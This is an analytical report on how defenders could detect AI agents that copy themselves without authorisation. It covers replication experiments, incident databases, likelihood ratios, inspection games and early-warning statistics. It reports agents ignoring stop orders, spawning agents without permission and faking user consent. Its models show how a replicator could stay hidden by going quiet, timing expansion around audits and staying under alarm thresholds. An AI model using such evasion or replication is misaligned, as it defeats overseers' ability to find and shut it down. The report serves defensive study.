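# Decoys and Active Probing versus Incident Trends for Detecting Adaptive AI Replicators

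## What defenders are looking for and how evidence is weighed

An AI replicator is an AI agent that obtains computing resources and runs working copies of itself without authorisation. An agent here is a language model joined to a harness, the ordinary software that lets the model run commands, read files and work through many steps without a person approving each one. To copy itself, the agent has to put its harness and instructions on another machine. In most versions of the threat, it also has to copy the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Some agents could replicate without copying the weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents like the open-source OpenClaw, describes programs that are defined by a few text files and rely on an outside model, so copying the text files is enough.

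Researchers treat replication as a separate danger because a copy on somebody else's computer keeps running after the developer switches off the original. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides the ability to replicate into obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping access to it. The institute adds that a model that succeeds at every part might still fail at the whole task.

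To find out whether replicators are at large, defenders can count the incidents that others report, or they can set out decoys and run tests that a hidden agent might respond to. Both methods depend on the agents' behaviour, which the methods themselves can change.

### Lineages that adapt

A lineage is a replicator together with the copies descended from it, and the copies need not be identical. *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, describes a simple form of inheritance that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried out in 2026. Successive instances of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted to configure AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each inherited notes on the previous one's strategies and failures. A population of lineages is adaptive if its members' chance of detection changes over time in response to what defenders do.

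Replicators can become harder to detect through selection, without anyone reasoning about how to evade detection. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders have a 50% chance each month of finding and removing any given copy in one half of a population of 100, and a 5% chance for any copy in the other half, because the two halves happen to behave differently. Ignoring new copies, about 6 of the conspicuous copies and 43 of the inconspicuous ones remain after three months. The average monthly chance of detection has dropped from 27.5% to about 11%, although no copy has changed its behaviour. This selection works only through removals, so defenders catch copies before their detection rate falls, and defenders who watch without removing anything cause no selection.

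An agent that adapts strategically reasons about who may be watching and acts on its conclusion, possibly before defenders have removed a single copy. This ability already exists in some form. Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* recounts a British government safety test in which an Anthropic model reasoned about how believable its behaviour would look to a human observer. Evading surveillance across the internet for months would be much harder than fooling one person during a test, but it involves the same kind of reasoning.

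### What laboratories have shown

The most direct evidence on capability comes from Palisade Research, a security laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) connected two containers (isolated software environments that stand in for separate machines) on a server with the graphics processors that large models need. One container held the agent and the other a deliberately vulnerable web application. In a single prompt, the team told the agent to break into the target, extract login details and install a full copy of a model and its harness there. They tracked eight milestones in each run and counted a success only when the new copy answered queries.

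| Model | Release | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | n/a | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

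The rise from 6% to 81% is between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, which were released nine months apart, though press coverage described it as a year's progress. The improvement came from the tedious systems work after the break-in and had little to do with better hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs and found the weights in 35, but moved them across in only 8. Opus 4.6 moved the weights in every run in which it found them.

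The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves in the strict sense, because they run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights. They instead installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one demonstration, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

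Air and colleagues acknowledge that their test setup differed from the open internet. Each target had one easy vulnerability, no firewall and no intrusion detection, and each stored its login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also specified which machine to attack. On the open internet, an agent would have to find machines that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with large enough processors. Air and colleagues think this search, which they did not test, is probably the main bottleneck.

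They also measured whether agents can replicate, but left open whether agents would try without being told to. The evidence they cite on this is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that over half of the models they tested attempted replication under operational pressure, while the UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

A public simulator based on the experiment projects 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, it chains together the measured success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Simple compounding gives about the same figure. Air and colleagues report that a round of copying takes 30 to 60 minutes. At 45 minutes per round, twelve hours hold 16 rounds, and 81% growth per round yields roughly 13,000 copies (1.81 to the power of 16). If, hypothetically,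 only one attempt in ten found a usable machine, growth per round would fall to 8.1%, and the same twelve hours would yield three or four copies. Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit, and nearly all of the projected growth depends on the assumption about targets.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports on a prototype worm from the University of Toronto and partner institutions that runs its model on the processors of the machines it infects. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on cheap household hardware. In one, according to Banyan Hill, a 26-billion-parameter model running across 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. In a separate trial, the model GLM-5.2 spread through all eight devices of a simplified virtual network in four of five attempts, although it installed a smaller model on them. Anthropic found that models of 30 billion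 parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the work had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

### Break-ins, escapes and populations

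News coverage in 2026 used "rogue AI" for several different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside. He says the first two have happened and the other two are hypothetical.

A break-in is unauthorised access to somebody's system, and it can happen without an escape, in which an agent gets out of its test environment by its own efforts. For example, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, which left the test environments connected to the internet although the models were told in the prompt that they had no connection. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a repository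 for AI models, involved both a break-in and an escape, as The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* recounts.

In an established population, copies run on machines that the developer does not control, and each copy starts, on average, at least one working successor before defenders remove it. If the average is lower, the population dies out, however dramatic the first break-in was. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, relaying TechCrunch, notes that engineers have so far contained incidents by switching the models off. This is enough only while no copies run outside the developer's control.

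No public report had confirmed an established population of self-replicating AI by late 2026. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated self-replicating AI as a future development that Anthropic warns is close. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* makes the narrower point that Palisade's result does not prove uncontrolled spread online. Joshua Achiam, chief futurist at OpenAI, is less sure about the present. He wrote that "It isn't obvious how many rogue AIs there are today" (quoted in *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Achiam was expressing uncertainty about the number of rogue AIs, which need not copy themselves, and did not report a replicating population. His doubt is still compatible with the lack of a confirmed case, since a population that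 avoids detection would also go unconfirmed.

### Three ways of looking

Passive monitoring means drawing conclusions from reported incidents that the defender did not provoke. One example is Google's count of zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports at least 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. An analyst worried about replicators might wonder whether they contributed to the August figure.

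A decoy, or honeypot, is a system or resource with no legitimate user, so any use of it is suspicious. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the security company Symantec put up a fake exposed AI server in the summer of 2026, and that an AI agent called Skynet soon attacked it and passed along its entire instruction set. People had built Skynet to find exposed AI systems, recruit them into a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and mine cryptocurrency, and had authorised it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Skynet comes closer to the definition of a replicator than anything else in the public record, but people wrote its instructions and set its goal. Symantec also did not state how many victims Skynet compromised, so the report does not show whether it could sustain itself.

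With active probing, the defender deliberately changes something and measures whether hidden agents respond. In a hypothetical example, a hosting company randomly picks half of its GPU accounts and asks their holders to confirm their identity again. An agent running on stolen accounts would lose its machines or have to move. If large transfers of model weights then jump among the challenged accounts and stay flat among the rest, something in the challenged half reacted. The random split makes this comparison useful because a busy month on the internet affects both halves alike.

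### Weighing an observation

Each of these methods ends in an observation, and the observation has to bear on a hypothesis. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation *E* is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under another:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid \text{replicators present})}{P(E \mid \text{replicators absent})}$$

A defender multiplies their prior odds on the hypothesis by this ratio to get the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

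Air and colleagues list the traces that a replicator would leave, including large file transfers and newly started model servers, but concede that both are routine wherever people work on machine learning. Suppose an alert fires whenever a machine receives more than 100 gigabytes and starts serving a language model within a day. (The numbers from here on are invented.) At an AI research centre, the alert fires in 99% of weeks if a replicator is present and in 98% if none is. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.01, so the alert is almost no evidence of a replicator. At an animation studio, which owns powerful processors but has no reason to host a language model, the same alert fires with a probability of 60% if a replicator has arrived and 0.2% if not, a ratio of 300. The alert is strong evidence there, but if the odds of a replicator were 1 to 10,000 beforehand, they would rise only to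 3 to 100, a probability of about 3%.

How alarming an incident is does not affect its weight as evidence. Criminals now run autonomous agents that break into companies, steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency, so reports of such attacks will appear every month whether or not a self-sustaining population of replicators exists. The likelihood ratio of these reports for that question is therefore close to 1. Symantec's single contact does nearly settle a different question, whether criminals use autonomous agents at all. August's 22 zero-day exploits are evidence of replicators only to the extent that replicators would make such a month more likely than human attackers with good tools already do.

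Adaptation lowers the numerator of the ratio, which is how often the alert fires when agents arrive. Suppose the agents have come to expect surveillance and now trigger the studio's alert in 6% of cases instead of 60%. The ratio drops from 300 to 30, so an alert is still strong evidence, but the alert now misses 94% of arrivals. If the false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 0.2%, the same change in behaviour would lower the ratio from 12 to 1.2, and an alert would then be almost no evidence.

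The defender also needs a basis for the 60% figure. An estimate from experiments like Palisade's, in which the agents follow instructions and have no reason to hide, will tend to be too high for a population whose conspicuous members are already gone. For incident counts, decoys and probes alike, the defender therefore has to determine which observations remain more probable under one hypothesis than under the other when the agents expect to be watched.

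## How incident counts are produced and how adaptation changes them

On 23 February 2026, an AI agent with access to the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, deleted or archived hundreds of her emails while she repeatedly told it to stop. Over 17 days, people wrote 112 posts about it on X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) merged all 112 into a single incident in *Scheming in the wild*. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, added the same episode as number 1542 between May and July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

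Before this episode could enter an incident count, somebody had to notice it, recognise it as misbehaviour and report it. An analyst or a language model then had to classify the report and match it with others about the same event. Yue was an unusually good witness because she was watching at the time and her job is to think about agents that ignore instructions.

The people involved in most incidents are poorly placed to notice or report them. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent in Australia that removed a gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user got the place. The user did not know this at the time, and the member who lost the place presumably had no reason to suspect that software was responsible. Developers who recognise an incident may be unable to publish it because their employer's code is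 confidential.

Reports also arrive late. Agents from OpenAI compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another event from some weeks earlier. The count for the latest month is therefore usually too low when analysts first publish it.

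### A model of the count

A visible act is anything an agent does that leaves a trace a person could notice. The reporting rate is the share of visible acts that someone notices, reports and classifies correctly. After analysts have merged duplicates, the expected incident count is

$$C = N \times v \times r$$

where *N* is the number of agents, *v* is the average number of visible acts per agent in the period and *r* is the reporting rate. In practice the count also includes false reports and incidents with other causes, which this simple version leaves out.

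Suppose that a count of incidents caused by replicators falls from 100 a month to 20. With invented numbers, at least three histories fit.

| | Agents | Visible acts per agent per month | Reporting rate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Defenders removed most agents | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Agents multiplied and became twenty times quieter | 4,000 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 20 |
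| People lost interest in reporting | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 20 |

A count of 20 is equally probable under all three histories, so the fall in the count does not show whether the defenders are winning. To tell 200 agents from 4,000, they need separate information about *v* or *r*.

Incident counts can also rise because reporting changes. If a new law required companies to report incidents and the reporting rate went from 0.2 to 0.3, the count would rise by half even though the agents and their behavior had not changed.

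### The Loss of Control Observatory

The largest public effort to count misbehaving AI agents is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with funding from UK AISI. It relies on people posting screenshots of AI systems behaving badly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned an AI system, used a word associated with scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both.

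Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when unsure and to presume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents, about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

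The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which the scoring guide reserves for clear evidence with some weakness, such as a partial transcript or a minor act. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was slightly higher, at 0.77, and it gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task. These results are reassuring for posts like those 52, which the team picked to include both clear examples and irrelevant posts. But in the full stream, only about one post in 200 qualified. If the model wrongly accepted 0.1% of the irrelevant posts (a hypothetical rate), it would add about 180 false reports to the 895. A test on 52 posts is far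 too small to detect an error rate that low.

Deduplication also took judgement. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of act within 60 days, which left 690 incidents. A review of the larger groups raised the figure to 698, mainly by splitting merged groups. For example, six posts about Claude deleting data described six different events. The review also split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. The paper's descriptions show that two of these posts were later reports of events already on the list, but errors of this size hardly affect the total.

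The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If people had merely been talking more about bad AI behaviour, all three figures should have risen by similar factors, so the comparison partly controls for changes in the reporting rate.

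It is only partial because users may also have learned to post better evidence, which the scoring rewards. The data also don't measure how many agents were in use, and OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during this period. If we use the 1.7-fold rise to estimate the change in reporting, a 2.9-fold rise remains to be explained. If the number of agents in use had roughly tripled in those months, the average agent would have misbehaved no more often than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this and say their method cannot reliably track changes in a model's propensity to scheme.

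### The summer of 2026

The Observatory published new figures at the end of August. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. There were 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, and the total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) led with the near-doubling between June and July.

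The same figures look less dramatic over a longer period. The previous peak was 10.5 incidents a day in March. The rate fell by about half to 5.3 a day in June (158 incidents), then rose to 8% above the March peak. It seems unlikely that half of the world's AI agents disappeared between March and June, or that their behavior temporarily improved. A change in what people noticed and posted seems more likely, and news of the July break-ins may well have prompted users to start posting screenshots on X again. Nobody has published the data that would confirm this.

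NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes another route for reports, which OpenAI opened in September. The company will regularly disclose misaligned behaviour, starting with six cases from training and evaluation. Disclosure is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what qualifies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from the same month that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these took place inside the companies, where no user of X could have seen them, so they can't be used to calculate a reporting rate for the Observatory. They suggest how far public counts could rise if the companies published more of what they already hold.

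### Misbehaving products and replicators

The Observatory counts misbehaviour by deployed systems, meaning products that people had installed and were using. Two of its cases come close to replication. In one, Google's Gemini reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files while in a mode that allowed it only to plan. In the other, an agent called JARVIS created and deployed an agent called VISION without asking, apparently to cope with too much work. Both cases became public because a user saw what the agent had done.

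A replicator on a hijacked server has no user to take a screenshot. The server's owner may notice a slow machine or a strange bill but will not have a transcript, and the Observatory's scoring instructions assign a score of 0 to posts without one. The Observatory still included at least one case without a transcript, based on an email exchange, but its reporting rate for replicators must be close to zero. An established population could therefore have grown or died out during the winter without much effect on the count's rise from 65 to 319.

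The AI Incident Database has no such requirement, but its monthly count of new entries partly reflects what Atherton, who compiled the list of additions for May to July 2026, had been researching. The list has 148 entries, 11 of which he puts in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. It includes a cluster from Kosovo because election coverage there prompted him to search local news and work backwards. Some of the listed events are several years old, while several agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off. Atherton warns against reading the clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

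The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news articles. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is its entry for the news about the Observatory's July figures, so the monitor has a single item for what the Observatory counted as more than 300 incidents. According to the OECD, incidents have recently received more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. An analyst could therefore use the same articles to report a rise in the amount of coverage or a fall in its share of AI news.

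Classification also adds noise. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on the same kind of scale as the Observatory's 0.70. Language models did at least as well on severity, but when assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Rewording the instructions brought the best model up to the human standard. Changing a tracker's model or instructions can therefore make the number of "serious" incidents jump on the day of the change. MIT plans to reclassify its whole archive with the new set-up, which avoids a break in the series, but previously published figures will no longer match.

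### Selection for low visibility

Even if a good count of replicator incidents existed, with a constant reporting rate of 0.2, selection alone could make it misleading. As an invented example, suppose a population starts with 900 noisy agents, which each commit 0.5 visible acts a month, and 100 quiet agents, which each commit 0.02. Copies behave like the agent they came from. Defenders follow up the reports and remove agents, so the noisy group halves every month. They rarely find the quiet agents, whose number grows by 40% a month.

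| Month | Noisy agents | Quiet agents | All agents | Expected reports that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90.4 |
| 1 | 450 | 140 | 590 | 45.6 |
| 2 | 225 | 196 | 421 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 113 | 274 | 387 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 56 | 384 | 440 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 28 | 538 | 566 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 14 | 753 | 767 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 1,054 | 1,061 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 1,476 | 1,479 | 6.3 |

After eight months the population is up by about 48% and the count is down by about 93%. The count correctly indicates a decline for the first three months, when the whole population is shrinking. From month 3 to month 6 the population doubles while the count falls by nearly two-thirds. The count then rises from 4.4 to 6.3, but this is well within the random variation of such small numbers. It returns to its original level of about 90 only after 16 months, when there are about 22,600 agents.

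The error arises because the number of agents per report changes without anyone noticing. It starts at 11. An analyst who managed to measure that starting ratio and kept using it would estimate 69 agents in month 8, when there are 1,479, or 237 per report.

This result depends on two assumptions. First, the quiet agents must grow in number despite everything the defenders do. Otherwise both groups would shrink, and the falling count would reflect a real decline. Second, copies must inherit their parent's noisiness. Otherwise removing the noisy agents would not make the next generation quieter. In the example, the count is uninformative about the quiet agents because the defenders succeed against the noisy ones. Whether the pattern of the remaining reports could reveal a real collapse is a separate statistical problem.

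### Warning levels

Incident counts inform judgements about how worried a government should be. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale from 0 to 5. It uses "indications and warning", an intelligence method in which analysts list in advance the behaviours that would signal a threat, then look for documented cases. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

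| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indications in research or controlled evaluations only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns across deployments or uses |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
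| 5 | Fundamental failure of control, ineffective corrections, harm at scale |

The scale does have one advantage over a raw count, because Level 4 mentions three or more indicators appearing together in a single case. One well-documented find, such as a hijacked server with a working copy and evidence of how it got there, could therefore justify serious concern even in a month with few reports.

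Somebody still has to make that find, because up to Level 4 the levels rise with what people have observed, and at Level 0 the absence of observed indicators counts as normal operation. In the selection example, 90 reports a month would look like Level 4, or at least Level 3. By month 8, six reports a month from different places could pass for the isolated incidents of Level 2, although the population has grown by half. Level 4 does include concealment, but only concealment that analysts have evidence of and that has therefore at least partly failed.

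The scale would be safer if it also reported how likely defenders would have been to detect a population if one existed. Readers could then distinguish Level 0 under good surveillance from Level 0 under almost none. Verma, one of the three people who proposed the scale, has since argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

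### Deliberate quiet

When an agent that suspects surveillance reduces its visible acts, the growth it gives up depends on which acts it drops.

Some visible acts contribute nothing to replication. The highest-scoring incident in the Observatory's data involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post that attacked him by name. An agent interested only in spreading could skip such posts without hindering its replication, but it would still have to get access to machines, move a model onto them and run it.

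An invented growth rule shows what happens when an agent cuts back on these necessary acts. Suppose an agent makes *a* attempts to copy itself each month and each attempt produces 0.2 new copies on average. Suppose also that the monthly risk of removal is 0.02*a*², because investigators who find several traces can connect them. The population's monthly growth is then

$$g(a) = 0.2a - 0.02a^2$$

Growth peaks at 50% a month when an agent makes five attempts a month. It is 18% at one attempt and zero at ten, where removals cancel it out. Over a year, a lineage making five attempts a month multiplies about 130-fold and one making a single attempt about sevenfold, so cutting attempts from five to one leaves the lineage roughly one-eighteenth as large.

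Small reductions in visible activity slow growth much less than large ones. Going from five attempts to four removes a fifth of the visible acts but lowers growth only from 50% to 48%. Defenders should therefore expect any agent that takes detection into account to reduce its visible activity somewhat, and should be more sceptical of explanations that require very large reductions.

This helps to distinguish between the two explanations for the fall from 100 incidents to 20. Under the same rule, agents that became twenty times quieter would each go from 5 attempts a month to 0.25, and their population would grow at just under 5% a month, taking about 29 months to quadruple. If the count fell over three years, 4,000 quiet agents remain possible. If it fell over two months, the agents would have had to multiply first and go quiet afterwards, and the count should have peaked before it fell.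 The argument is weaker if most of the visible acts were dispensable, because the agents could then have dropped them without slowing their growth.

Better tracing slows replicators even when it produces no extra reports. If defenders doubled the risk of removal, to 0.04*a*², the best pace would fall from 5 attempts to 2.5 and the fastest possible growth from 50% to 25%. Reports per agent would halve if the reporting rate stayed the same. Part of the resulting drop in the count would come from agents making fewer attempts, but the number of agents would also grow more slowly.

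### What victims notice

An agent running on hijacked machines cannot fully control whether their owners discover it. A large model uses processors, memory and power for as long as it runs, and an owner who reads the electricity bill carefully may notice. The agent can reduce the load, but only by giving up some of the computing power it took the machine for. Owners also discover intrusions in ways that have little to do with the agent's conduct, for instance when they replace hardware or investigate a fault. To avoid all such discoveries, an agent would have to predict correctly how thousands of owners will behave.

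These discoveries could help distinguish between the two explanations that fit the incident count equally well. Suppose, for illustration, that each hijacked machine runs one agent and that its owner has a 2% chance each month of discovering it, whatever the agent does. A population of 200 agents would then lead to about 4 discoveries a month, and 4,000 agents to about 80. If defenders recorded these discoveries separately from the incidents that agents cause by their visible acts, a month with 5 discoveries would be strong evidence against the larger population. To keep this count low, quiet agents would have to make owners less likely to discover them, which is harder than changing their own behaviour.

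Victims can misclassify what they report. An owner who finds strange software on a server knows that something is wrong but has no reason to blame an AI agent, and will probably call it a cryptocurrency miner and delete it. Victims' reports can therefore help detect AI replicators only if someone examines at least a sample of the machines before their owners wipe them.

The advantage also shrinks when the agent works inside an organisation that gave it access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) warns that such an agent can gather data, credentials and influence through steps that its permissions each allow. Nobody is then a victim in the ordinary sense, because the organisation expects the machines and the bills. Agents can also corrupt the records. Among the cases in the Observatory's August report, IT之家 lists an agent that inserted fake user messages to simulate consent and another that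 imitated its user's writing style to invent an instruction to delete source code. A manager who later checks the log may find what looks like an employee's approval and see no incident.

### An opponent who knows the alarm rule

Many defenders would act on a count by setting a threshold, such as investigating whenever reports exceed 20 in a month. Game theorists have long studied what happens when the other side knows such a rule, originally for arms control. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection Games* (2002). In their basic setting, an inspector with limited resources receives noisy data about an inspectee that may be breaking an agreement. The inspector chooses a rule for raising the alarm that keeps false alarms to a tolerable rate. An inspectee that decides to cheat picks the method this rule is least likely to catch.

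The inspector should therefore judge a rule by how well it performs against the violation it is worst at detecting. A threshold tuned to last year's incidents may do badly on this test, since the opponent may change its behaviour. With a reporting rate of 0.2, a threshold of 20 reports a month corresponds to about 100 visible acts. The 4,000 agents in the earlier example, at 0.025 visible acts each, produce exactly that many, and they could double in number without exceeding the threshold if each agent halved its visible acts.

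Inspection games usually have a single opponent, whereas replicators may belong to competing lineages. An agent that commits a visible act gets the whole benefit, but all the agents share the risk of setting off a general investigation. Agents that do not coordinate would therefore tend to commit too many visible acts in total to avoid an investigation, and none of them may know how many others exist. This gives defenders some hope that a population will cross a threshold that a single careful opponent would stay below. That hope is weak because agents may coordinate, and Eastern Eye notes reports that hundreds of them worked together in one hacking campaign in 2026.

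Defenders can also make the alarm harder to avoid by testing the total over a long period as well as each month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that causes other than replicators produce an average of 10 reports a month and replicators add 3. Over a year, an alarm set at more than 20 reports in any month has about a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 26% chance of catching the replicators. An alarm set at more than 143 reports for the whole year has about the same false-alarm rate and an 84% chance of catching them. Both calculations treat reports as independent random events. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir discuss the same problem in nuclear accounting, where an operator might divert a little material each month. If the inspector does not mind when the alarm comes, the best test against an operator who can spread the diversion freely uses the total. With replicators, delay matters a great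 deal, because a population that grows by 40% a month multiplies more than fiftyfold in a year.

Random timing helps where defenders can carry out audits themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lineage gains 10 machines in any month in which it expands without an audit and loses 40 if an audit catches it expanding. Expansion breaks even when the chance of an audit is 20%. If the defender has a 25% chance of auditing in any month, the lineage loses 2.5 machines on average each time it expands, even if it knows that probability. If the defender instead does the same average number of audits on a published schedule, one every four months, the lineage can expand in the other three and gain 30 machines per cycle.

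Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir also find that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and credibly sticking to it, because the inspectee may then prefer to comply. This works when the inspectee has a tolerable lawful option, as a state does when a nuclear treaty lets it keep its reactors running. A replicator already holds its machines without authorisation, so the announcement may pause its expansion but would not remove the copies already running. Defenders would also have to know roughly what an agent stands to gain and lose, which nobody has measured for AI replicators. A defender who relies on incident counts alone cannot use random audits, because users and victims decide what they look at and the defender only chooses what to do with their reports.

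## Statistical warning signs of collapse in count data

The same incident count could come from 200 ordinary agents or 4,000 quiet ones, but the way the count fluctuates might distinguish them. Some populations recover more slowly from disturbances as they near a tipping point. Ecologists and epidemiologists call this critical slowing down and look for it in the size and persistence of a population's random fluctuations. If AI replicators behaved the same way, a defender could use the fluctuations in a falling series of reports to judge whether the replicator population was about to die out.

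### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Suppose that a population has an equilibrium, a size at which new copies balance removals, and let *x* be its current distance from that size. Small disturbances fade at a return rate λ, while random events keep pushing the population away again. The simplest equation with both features is

$$dx = -\lambda x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where σ is the strength of the random pushes and *dW* stands for noise without memory. In each unit of time, the pushes add σ² to the variance of *x*, and the return to equilibrium takes away 2λ times the variance already there:

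$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}(x) = \sigma^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

The variance settles where the two terms cancel:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

Over an interval Δt, a deviation shrinks on average by a factor of exp(−λΔt), and the pushes that arrive in the meantime have nothing to do with it. The lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one measurement and the next, is therefore

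$$\mathrm{AC}(1) = e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t}$$

If λ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 a month and σ stays the same, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², so the population strays further from equilibrium. With monthly measurements (Δt = 1), the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 because the population takes longer to return.

The return rate has a concrete meaning in the simplest epidemic model, in which people can catch the disease again after recovering. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review by Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), works through this model. For replicators, vulnerable machines take the place of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 vulnerable machines, that each copy makes 1.2 new copies a month when almost every machine is free, and that defenders clean occupied machines at a rate of 0.2 a month without fixing the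 vulnerability. The return rate is the difference between these two rates, 1.0 a month, and at equilibrium copies occupy about 8,300 machines. If defenders raise the removal rate to 1.1, the return rate falls tenfold to 0.1, and the equilibrium falls to about 830 machines. The variance rises only 5.5-fold, because a smaller population also produces fewer random events. At a removal rate of 1.2, copies can no longer replace themselves, and the population dies out.

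The theory requires an equilibrium and a slow approach to the tipping point. A lineage that is still growing exponentially has no equilibrium, so these formulas do not apply to it. Similar formulas do apply to a population that cannot yet sustain itself and exists only because new agents keep escaping. Each escape starts a short chain of copies, and the chains get longer as the population comes closer to sustaining itself. Slowing down can therefore precede a population's emergence as well as its collapse.

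### Rolling windows and their choices

Defenders cannot observe λ directly, so they would have to estimate the variance and autocorrelation from a series of counts. The usual procedure is to subtract the slow trend from the data, calculate both statistics within a window of fixed length, say 40 months, then move the window forward by a month and repeat. This produces a new series for each statistic.

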